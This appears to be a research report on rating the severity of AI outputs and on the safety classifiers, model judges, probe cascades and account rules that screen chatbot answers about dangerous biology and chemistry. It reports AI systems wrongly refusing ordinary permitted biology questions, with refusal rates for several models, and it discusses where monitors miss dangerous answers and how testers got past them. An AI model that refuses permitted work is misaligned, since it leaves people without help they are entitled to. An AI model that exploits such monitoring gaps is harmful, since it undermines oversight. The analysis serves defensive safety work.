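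Experts can also write criteria for other people to apply. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria, developed with psychologists and psychiatrists, for answering users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who were not domain experts then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. An hour of expert time can cover far more texts this way, as long as each criterion describes something a non-specialist can recognise. Non-specialists may be able to tell whether a chatbot encourages a delusion, but they usually cannot tell whether a laboratory step would work.

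## Written specifications and model judges in place of scarce labels

Specialists can also write criteria for language models to apply. A developer with almost no real examples can describe the forbidden content, have one model write thousands of examples and have another grade them. This works well for identifying outputs on dangerous topics, but there is much less evidence that it can rank outputs on those topics by severity.

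### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system from a list of written rules, called a constitution. In the published example, which concerns chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing, preparing or delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading the controls on such chemicals. The harmless part lists topics the classifier should allow, such as school chemistry, batteries and cooking. Listing these topics proved essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

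A language model without safety training then writes queries in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The team adds translations, paraphrases, simulated attacks and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. Each synthetic text gets its label from the category the model was writing for, so people don't have to label the texts one by one.

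The team trains one classifier to read what the user writes and another to read the answer. The answer classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through. Its training loss is

*L* = λ*L*₀ + Σₜ CE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it is not, *p*ₜ is the score after *t* tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy between them. *L*₀ rewards the model for predicting the text itself, and λ sets how much that counts. If the score climbs during an answer, the classifier is becoming surer that the finished text will fall into a forbidden category. The later sentences need not be more dangerous than the earlier ones.

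Finally, the team chose a threshold for each classifier by trying many pairs and keeping the one that caught the most attacks without blocking too much harmless text. On one set of ordinary conversations, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. Two other sets had looser limits of 5%.

An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attack prompts with the classifiers and 14% without them. This is a strong result for a system whose training examples of dangerous text were mostly synthetic.

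A rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is small for users but large compared with the prevalence of catastrophic outputs. Across 100 million conversations, it would mean 380,000 extra refusals. If ten of those conversations were catastrophic and the classifier caught all ten, only one in 38,000 of the extra refusals would be correct.

### Membership of a category

The classifier learns whether a text belongs to a category. For example, the content that Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier should treat as harmless includes cooking and batteries, but also creating a bomb, planning a school shooting and counterfeiting money. Anthropic lists these harmful topics because they don't involve chemical weapons. A perfect version of the classifier would give a plan for a school shooting the same score as instructions for making a sandwich, which is also on the list.

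As with any safe/unsafe labels, the ideal score is the same for a question about ordering a restricted chemical and a complete plan to use it as a weapon, because both fall in the forbidden category.

A developer could write severity levels into the rules instead, as Ding and colleagues did for FlexGuard. The people who wrote the rules would then decide the order of severity. A classifier can learn to reproduce that order from synthetic texts, but the texts provide no evidence that the order is correct.

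A synthetic label also doesn't depend on whether the text would work. If a developer asked a model for harmful answers about forging concert tickets, the forger's long, useless answer would go into the training set as harmful. His short, correct answer probably wouldn't be in the set, because a model asked for examples of forgery advice is unlikely to produce a number puzzle.

Checking for correctness automatically is also hard. To test the system, Sharma and colleagues had a model compare each answer with a list of points that commonly appeared in an unguarded model's answers. They acknowledge that these rubrics sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from specific, actionable information. Long answers could be much less useful than their scores suggested. Because the list came from another model's answers, an error that both models made could earn credit.

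For blocking, however, a developer may not need the order of severity. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a project that has many steps, all of which must succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with fully detailed help and a 50% chance with half the detail. Their most successful tester, on a generous reading, got full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then

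0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the chance of completing each of 50 independent steps falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing them all falls from about 8% to about two in a million. A classifier that blocks a good share of the answers, in no particular order, could therefore prevent nearly all the harm.

This depends on the person needing the model at every step. For someone stuck on a single step, the chance of success falls only from 95% to 77%, so it matters a great deal which answers the classifier misses.

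### How well model judges agree with specialists

A model can also grade outputs directly by reading each one alongside a rubric. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison between a model judge and specialists. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers to 25 instructions in their own field, and the model judged the same pairs. The specialists agreed with the model 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

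Those models are now obsolete, and later results are often much better. VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, is the most instructive example because its designers published results for two versions of their judge. According to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the early judge matched a clinician's rating 41–60% of the time, depending on the aspect of the conversation. Clinicians matched each other 36–48% of the time, so by this measure the judge was as good as a clinician.

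But the judge rated 88% of the chatbots' behaviour "Best Practice", compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated behaviour "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, but the judge never did, which makes it useless for finding the worst outputs. The agreement rate barely reflects this failure, because missing all of those cases lowers it by at most seven percentage points.

The designers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed sequence, which *VERA-MH* (2026) credits with helping to raise agreement. When Bentley and colleagues tested the revised judge, its Krippendorff's alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among individual clinicians. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a consensus of three contains less random error than one person's rating. The result is still the best evidence that a model can apply a specialist rubric about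 as consistently as specialists do.

However, the rubric has only one level for serious harm, so failing to mention a crisis line when a user needs one gets the same rating as describing a method of suicide. The judge could match the clinicians' ratings perfectly without ever identifying which of these two failures is worse.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), a model judge also agreed well with human annotators but had a consistent bias. Two medically trained annotators and GPT-5-mini graded 88 conversations. On three aspects of safety and accuracy, the annotators agreed with each other 57–68% of the time, and the model agreed with each of them 63–82% of the time. But the model put 69.3% of the conversations in the top class, while the annotators put 47.7% there after settling their disagreements.

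In chemistry and biology, the error was in a different direction. The ratings that Jin and colleagues collected from three safety experts also provided a check on a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. On 50 answers, the judge's harm scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts' average (95% interval 0.38 to 0.79) but were 18.4 points too high on a 100-point scale. The median excess was about 32 points for answers the experts considered safe and about 2 points for those they considered unsafe, so the judge greatly understated the difference between mild and severe answers.

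GPT-4o-mini is small and fairly old, so a stronger judge might do better. But judges from five other model families had rank correlations of only 0.42 to 0.58 with it on harm. The same kinds of judge agreed much more closely on whether a model had resisted pressure to misbehave, with correlations mostly around 0.8.

Jin and colleagues' rubric also has a criterion close to uplift, which measures how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. The experts agreed least on this criterion, with an alpha of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for the total harm score. A model judge trained to copy them would therefore have its least reliable labels here, where applying the legal definitions of catastrophic risk requires reliable ones.

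Model judges generally do better with simple questions and obvious harms. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a model agreed well with experts when it marked students' science answers right or wrong, but less well as the rubric became finer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Lay annotators similarly find insults easier to judge than instructions.

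Many tests of model judges don't check whether the judges rank severity correctly. In *MHSafeEval*, a model rated harm from 1 to 5, but two experts only said whether each dialogue was harmful. To compare the model's ratings with the experts' labels, the researchers counted any rating of 2 or more as "harmful", so a judge that reversed the order of levels 2 to 5 would have obtained the same result.

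### Whether models can supply expert labels

Language models now outscore virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and in a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models beat experts on several benchmarks. If specialists are scarce and models outperform them, having models write the labels seems natural.

The argument is strong for questions of fact. A capable model could notice that the forger's long answer recommends the wrong paper. It could also search the web for the digit rule in seconds, which a busy specialist might not bother to do. A rare and dangerous answer contains many such smaller claims, and a developer can test a judge on similar claims about harmless laboratory work.

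The argument is weaker for severity. A model that scores well on a knowledge test might still misjudge what other people could do with an answer, as the virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did, and no one would discover the mistake from outcomes.

Without outcomes, developers tend to fall back on agreement between models. But two models can agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges make the same error as

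*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each judge misses 10% of dangerous outputs independently, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both miss 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

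More accurate models help more, though they also tend to make more similar mistakes, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found. If the error rate of both judges in the example fell from 10% to 5%, the share that both miss would fall unless the correlation between their errors rose from 0.36 to about 0.84. Better judges are therefore probably worth having, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a vote count suggests, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues.

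Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the errors of language models correlate with those of commercial models built specifically to make decisions. One possible cause is that both types underuse the top levels of a scale, which would be particularly harmful when ranking catastrophic outputs.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no expert labels. They pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. A developer could apply this to severity by asking a judge whether answer A is more dangerous than answer B and, separately, whether B is more dangerous than A.

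In Gorbett and colleagues' tests on number comparisons and other factual claims, the check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't reveal the rest, because a judge that consistently puts two answers in the wrong order never contradicts itself. Training a judge to be consistent could make its errors harder to find.

Developers can also give the judge an expert's reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when the reference contradicted what judges had learned in training, their verdicts often followed the training, and that changing the instructions helped only a little. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping in incorrect references, so overriding them was partly justified. But a judge that overrides an incorrect reference may also override an expert's correct one.

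### Rating harms that have already happened

Models can rate severity more easily when the harm is already known. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of accidents and misuse involving AI. According to the AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, a pipeline of language models reads these reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

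*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the pipeline. One request to a Claude model summarised the reports and listed the harms. A separate request rated the severity of each harm without seeing the original commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with countable quantities. AI Incident Tracker now describes the pipeline's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts.

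When a report gives the number of people injured, the model only has to find the number and match it to a level. A harm scorer would have to predict that number from a text that nobody has used yet. Success at the tracker's task is therefore little evidence that a model can score harm, even though both scales may have a level called "catastrophic".

Incident reports would also make poor training labels. They describe what happened but may not include the output that contributed to it. Because reporting is voluntary, they are also not a representative sample of harm.

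Developers might be able to adapt one part of the method by having one model extract the technical claims from an output and another rate those claims without the surrounding text. This should make the rating less sensitive to alarming words or a confident tone, but it wouldn't add information about consequences.

### BioTIER's three tiers

BioTIER, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in July 2026, tests how finely AI systems separate dangerous from harmless biology. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026).

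| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics with the highest risk | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and harmless questions about risky topics | Everyone |

Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Experts can therefore agree on a rough ranking of danger, at least for requests. But the consensus rule may have excluded the prompts they disagreed about, so the benchmark doesn't show how finely they could rank difficult cases.

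Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. For each response, they recorded only whether the model supplied the substance of what the prompt asked for, which is the kind of yes-or-no question that model judges handle well. Three small language models voted on each response that an automatic block hadn't already settled, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time.

Models should refuse prompts in the two upper tiers when they come from the general public. The share of these prompts that models refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most. Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrongful refusals were concentrated among harmless questions about risky topics, such as virology and biosafety, so it had more trouble near the boundary between harmless and harmful questions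 than with biology in general.

The four strictest models also shared a weakness. One theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts they answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A developer who only compared these models with each other would have found them in agreement and might never have noticed the problem. The specialists found it because they had written down the theme in advance, which is a good argument for written specifications.

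BioTIER provides much less evidence about ranking, because its main refusal score pools the two upper tiers. Suppose one model refuses all 249 prompts in the top tier and answers all 149 in the middle tier. Another refuses all 149 in the middle tier but only 100 in the top tier. Both refuse 249 of 398 prompts, or 62.6%, but the second answers 149 of the top-tier prompts, which are the most dangerous.

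There is weak evidence that models distinguish between the tiers. Only ten hazardous prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts, and nine of those were in the top tier. But the top tier contains nearly two thirds of the hazardous prompts, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time.

The benchmark also doesn't assess whether an answer is correct, complete or useful, so a model that confidently gave a wrong answer to a dangerous question would fail just like one that gave expert help. That is reasonable for a test of refusals, but it leaves out most of what determines an output's severity.

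### A boundary that moves

BioTIER's results change because developers adjust their safeguards after release. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026. SecureBio has since begun to run it regularly, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes from October and November.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, earlier and later | Permitted prompts answered |
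|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9%, then 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.7 | 88.5%, then about 80% | Rose slightly, at 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99% both times | 37.3%, then 56.7% |

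Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the permitted prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, or about 28 more of the 144. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes the change to blocks outside the model, and Anthropic has said it has been reducing false positives in its classifiers.

Ten of the 24 permitted themes are deliberately close to the boundary, so these figures don't mean that the model refused about half of ordinary biology questions. If the prompts are spread evenly over the themes, a model that refused everything close to the boundary and answered everything else would score about 58%. The November result is near that figure. On the same assumption, the model in October must also have refused at least a third of the ordinary prompts.

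The change shows that a developer can block far fewer harmless prompts without giving up much safety on a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic may have retrained the classifier to better distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology, or it may have just raised a threshold that had been far too low. If nearly all the hazardous prompts already scored well above the new threshold, the increase would let through many more harmless prompts but hardly any more hazardous ones.

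If only the threshold changed, the results give a little information about order, because the prompts that got through had lower scores than those that stayed blocked. But the scores measure whether a prompt belongs to a forbidden category, not how dangerous it is. The prompts that stayed blocked also differ in danger, yet they all get the same refusal.

A model that refuses 99% of the 398 hazardous prompts still answers about four of them. Its score is the same whether those are the four mildest requests in the middle tier or four of the worst in the top tier.

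Specialists could build a direct test of ranking from the material they already have. Putting the 249 top-tier prompts in order would take at least about 1,630 comparisons. At 15 minutes per comparison, that is about 27 hours of work for each of the 15 specialists, which is feasible. To test a scorer of outputs, they would have to rank answers instead of prompts.

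## Fixed rules and staged review as alternatives to a severity score

A developer who can't rank outputs by severity can still decide in advance which ones need stricter handling. Rule-based escalation sends any output that meets a fixed condition to a second check, a stricter model or a human reviewer, whatever its severity score. The condition may concern the subject (a listed pathogen or chemical), the stage of work (acquiring, altering or producing it) or the user (someone whose identity and employer nobody has verified).

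Such rules avoid the ranking problem because specialists judge a category once instead of judging every output. Suppose the developer sends every question about how a number's last digit follows from its other digits to review, unless the user works for a ticketing company. The forger's innocent-looking puzzle would be reviewed, and nobody would have to decide whether it is worse than his other request. The rule would also send plenty of arithmetic homework to review. A rule triggered by the word "ticket" would catch the long, useless answer and miss the puzzle.

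### The expected-loss threshold

Let *p* be the probability that letting an output through leads to a loss *L*, and let *c* be the cost of a review that would prevent it. Review is worth the money when

*pL* > *c*

If the loss is $10 billion and a review costs $50 (20 minutes of a specialist's time at $150 an hour), the threshold is *p* = 50/10,000,000,000, or five in a billion. If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous outputs, the threshold doubles to ten in a billion.

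No developer can calibrate a scorer finely enough to confirm that a group of outputs has a probability of disaster below five in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 600 million such outputs without a disaster, and the only direct test is to let them all through and wait. If their true probability were exactly five in a billion, the test would cause three disasters on average, at a total cost of $30 billion.

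A cautious developer might respond by escalating everything that could be above the threshold. In the earlier example, ten of 100 million exchanges were catastrophic. If one in ten catastrophic outputs led to a $10 billion loss, the average exchange would have a *p* of ten in a billion, twice the threshold. Without a scorer that could reliably clear some exchanges, the developer would have to send all 100 million to review. That would cost $5 billion and take 33 million hours, about a year's work for 17,000 specialists. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the formula still favors reviewing everything, but there aren't 17,000 people qualified to do it.

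Suppose that only one in 1,000 catastrophic outputs led to such a loss. The average exchange would then be at one-fiftieth of the threshold. An exchange flagged by the scorer in that example is about 950 times as likely as the average one to be catastrophic, so it would be well above the threshold. Reviewing the 100,000 flagged exchanges would take about 17 specialists a year. Whether the developer needs 17 reviewers or 17,000 therefore depends on a guess about how often people would use a dangerous answer. Experts' guesses about such things vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, the middle half of the forecasts of a human-caused epidemic spanned a factor of 200.

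Review also requires ranking cases when staff are limited. A team that can read only 1,000 cases should read the 1,000 with the largest *pL*, but the developer turned to rules because nobody could rank cases that way.

Automatic checks relax this limit by making *c* much smaller. At a tenth of a cent per check, the threshold falls to one in ten trillion, so almost every exchange is worth checking, and checking all 100 million costs $100,000. Real systems therefore tend to use a cascade, which runs a cheap check on everything and spends more only on what that check flags.

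### A word list followed by a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) published figures for a simple cascade in *Deep Ignorance*. They used it to clean training data rather than check outputs, aiming to keep a language model from ever learning biology that might help with weapons.

A language model picked out specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on risky topics, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Any document with at least two of them went to a classifier built on ModernBERT, a small language model, and the classifier's output determined whether the document was removed.

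In tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but its precision was only 44–58% because terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" also appear in harmless documents. In the data for the final phase of training, 9.36% of documents met the two-term condition. The classifier removed 4.96% of all documents and kept the other flagged ones. It used a very cautious threshold, removing a document if any part scored above about 0.01, so it probably still removed a good deal of harmless text.

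Letting those documents back in caused no visible harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. The table covers the questions that models couldn't answer from the options alone.

| Training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% |
| Filtered with the blocklist only | 34.7% |
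| Filtered with the blocklist, then the classifier in the final phase | 33.9% |

Both filtered models used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion of 550 billion tokens, so the comparison tests the classifier only on the last 50 billion. Even so, the result is good for a procedure that added less than 1% to training compute.

The 98% recall was measured on documents that came largely from the same collection of papers as the blocklist, so it is weak evidence of recall on dangers that those papers don't discuss. Poor precision is also easier to accept in training data than in a live service, because losing one harmless document in 400 million barely affects a model, while wrongly blocking a scientist's question leaves the scientist without an answer.

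### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade that checks live conversations. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the response in a written taxonomy, and the category determines whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has three main parts:

- help with weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate use
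- high-risk dual-use help, such as assistance with modifying or propagating a self-replicating agent
- low-risk explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work

OpenAI drew these boundaries by working with outside experts to map the steps an attacker would have to complete. They called a step critical if it was essential to an attacker, common to several kinds of attacker, and one that AI would play a central part in completing. This rule is based on the stage of work and requires difficult judgements, but the experts make them once, and the monitor then only has to recognise the steps.

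| Tier | Task | Source of the test labels | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | Synthetic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous help from other biology | Biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the tiers made their errors independently, together they would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, of dangerous responses. This isn't an estimate of how the system performed in practice, because the topic classifier was tested on material resembling ordinary traffic, while the monitor was tested on hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed.

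The monitor also has to make some of the judgements that rules are supposed to avoid. The definition of high-risk dual-use help covers "meaningfully uplifting assistance", and the text alone often doesn't show how much an answer would help. Under the taxonomy, the monitor only has to choose a category rather than estimate severity, but that choice still depends partly on uplift.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that a blocked response triggers an automated review, and then a human reviews the case if necessary. The system can block any number of responses without ranking them, but human review requires a ranking once there are more blocked responses than people can read.

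OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more elaborate version of the same design. The first tier combines several topic classifiers, some of which use the model's internal activity instead of its text. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the reasoning model. In some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses an answer partway if the internal activity looks suspicious, and resumes only if a separate check finds the content harmless.

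When SecureBio tested this system on BioTIER, it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a system lets through can differ considerably in risk.

### Probes as a cheap first stage

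The classifiers that read internal activity are usually probes. While a language model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*P*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

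Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes as the first stage of a cascade for detecting requests about biological weapons. The cost of checking a harmless request is

*C* = *C*₁ + *fC*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the second-stage classifier, and with 5% of harmless requests going on, the total is 5.1% of the cost of running that classifier on everything. In the team's experiments, the best cascades were more than ten times cheaper and performed about as well.

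Some cascades did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes. A lenient probe in the first stage removes many harmless requests that the stronger classifier would have wrongly flagged, and few dangerous ones. But if the probe dismisses a dangerous request, that request never reaches the stronger classifier, so the error isn't corrected.

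The tests measured performance at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even a 0.1% rate would produce 100,000 false alarms in 100 million exchanges, so the results don't show how well such a cascade would work at the lower rates needed when monitoring for catastrophic outputs.

Anthropic has since built a cascade of this kind for live use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs, all aimed at CBRN content.

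| Design | Computing cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the response | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last design, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier. The final score is a weighted average of both stages' raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The team ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system used about 40 times less compute than the single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

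Staged review mainly reduces computing costs. The probe design refused slightly more traffic than the two designs above it in the table. Testers who tried to defeat it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier. These counts are too small to show which design is safer. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals in 100 million exchanges. If ten of those exchanges were catastrophic and the system caught them all, one refusal in 5,000 would be for a catastrophic output.

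### Why multiplying error rates is too optimistic

A cascade seems to ease the base-rate problem, because the false-positive rates of its stages multiply. The scorer from the earlier example has 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose it is preceded by a first stage that takes little compute, catches 98% of dangerous exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, both stages flag only 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.005%, of harmless exchanges. False alarms fall from 100,000 to 5,000, while recall falls only from 95% to 93.1%.

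In practice, most of the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are about subjects such as virology or toxicology, which the second stage is also most likely to get wrong. The two stages' false alarms are therefore correlated, and the formula that Gorbett and colleagues give for shared errors applies. With these two false-positive rates, the formula adds about 0.0069 times the correlation to the product of 0.00005, so a correlation of only 0.01 would more than double the combined rate.

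| Correlation between the stages' false alarms | False alarms in 100 million exchanges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 39,000 |
| 0.138 | 100,000 |

At a correlation of 0.138, the first stage passes on every harmless exchange that the second stage would flag, so the cascade produces as many false alarms as the second stage alone. It still saves computing time, because the more compute-intensive second stage processes only 5% of the traffic, but it saves the human reviewers no work.

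Correlated misses have the opposite effect on a cascade. An output escapes if either stage misses it, so fewer escape when both stages miss the same outputs. In the example, recall would rise from 93.1% to at most 95%.

When an output escapes only if every safeguard fails, safeguards that miss the same outputs give less protection. The ChatGPT agent had two safeguards arranged this way, its own training to refuse and the two-tier monitor. On difficult prompts written by testers with PhDs in relevant fields, the model's training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time, leaving 12.1% unsafe. If the monitor caught 80.4% of the unsafe responses, and its misses were independent of the model's, an unsafe response would reach the user on 2.4% of the prompts (0.121 × 0.196). If the monitor missed every unsafe response the model gave, the figure would be 12.1%.

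Developers try to reduce such overlap. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate" the safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that rankings of attempts to get dangerous answers differed more between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Using different methods therefore helps, but if all the training data is based on the same written definition of danger, every stage can still miss whatever that definition leaves out.

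### Rules about accounts and users

A rule can also apply to a user's record instead of a single output. According to OpenAI, a person would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months to cause serious harm with it. A developer can therefore wait for a pattern. OpenAI now runs a deeper automated review, and sometimes a manual one, on accounts that reach set risk thresholds. It may then monitor those accounts more closely, apply stricter limits or suspend them.

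Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. After 1,000 harmless exchanges, a user has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag would be a poor reason to investigate anyone. The chance of three or more flags is only 1.4%. If the monitor also flags 80% of dangerous answers, someone who needs ten of them would be flagged at least three times with a probability above 99.9%.

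This calculation again assumes that the monitor's errors are independent, but a vaccine researcher's questions resemble each other, so if the monitor flags one, it will probably flag many. The rule would pick out that researcher almost as reliably as an attacker. It would also miss an attacker who needed only one answer, as the forger did.

One solution for the researcher is verified access, where a developer checks who the users are and then allows them more. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model, released in June, that relies mainly on this safeguard. To get access, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with public benefit, has proper safety oversight and can control who uses the model. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and doesn't use automated monitors to block its answers in real time. The model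 still refuses requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for misuse and can withdraw access.

Verification supplies some of the context that a scorer lacks. A developer can check a record to see whether a user belongs to an approved organisation, while few other conditions can be checked without inferring them from text. But verification doesn't necessarily make a dangerous answer less dangerous. Suppose that verified users are trained biologists with laboratories, who are 100 times less likely than others to intend harm but 100 times more likely to succeed if they try. The probability of a loss, *p*, is then the same for both groups. Both factors are guesses, and a developer that relies on verification assumes that the reduction in bad intent is larger than the increase in the chance of success.

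An organisation's name is also incomplete evidence of purpose. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases had ties to real institutions, and those ties sometimes raised concern. Verification must therefore cover what the organisation does, and OpenAI reviews the proposed use as well as the applicant. Even then, a member of an approved organisation might misuse the model, or someone might steal an account.

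### The mirror-life objection

A list of dangerous subjects can include only dangers that somebody has already recognised. Until recently, hardly anyone had recognised the danger of mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life mostly uses one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists published a 299-page report arguing that such bacteria, which nobody has made, could be catastrophic for people, animals and plants.

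*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes an experiment done before a report on mirror bacteria came out. Twelve people with graduate training in biology, who didn't know about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and the other two had only the web. A language model graded their answers out of 100 against the report's conclusions.

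| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web | 28 |
| Biologists with the web only | 43 |
| A magazine article from 2010 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The biologists did about as well as the old article. They mostly accepted the model's first claims, including a mistaken one that the bacteria couldn't grow. Esvelt, who helped write the report, tried not to give hints when he questioned the models himself, but he knew which answers to doubt. The groups were tiny and the models are long out of date, so the scores don't indicate what current models would detect.

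The report and an accompanying article had 43 authors, all of whom at first doubted that mirror bacteria could thrive in the wild. Many changed their minds only after a long investigation. A list they drew up before that investigation would probably have left out mirror life.

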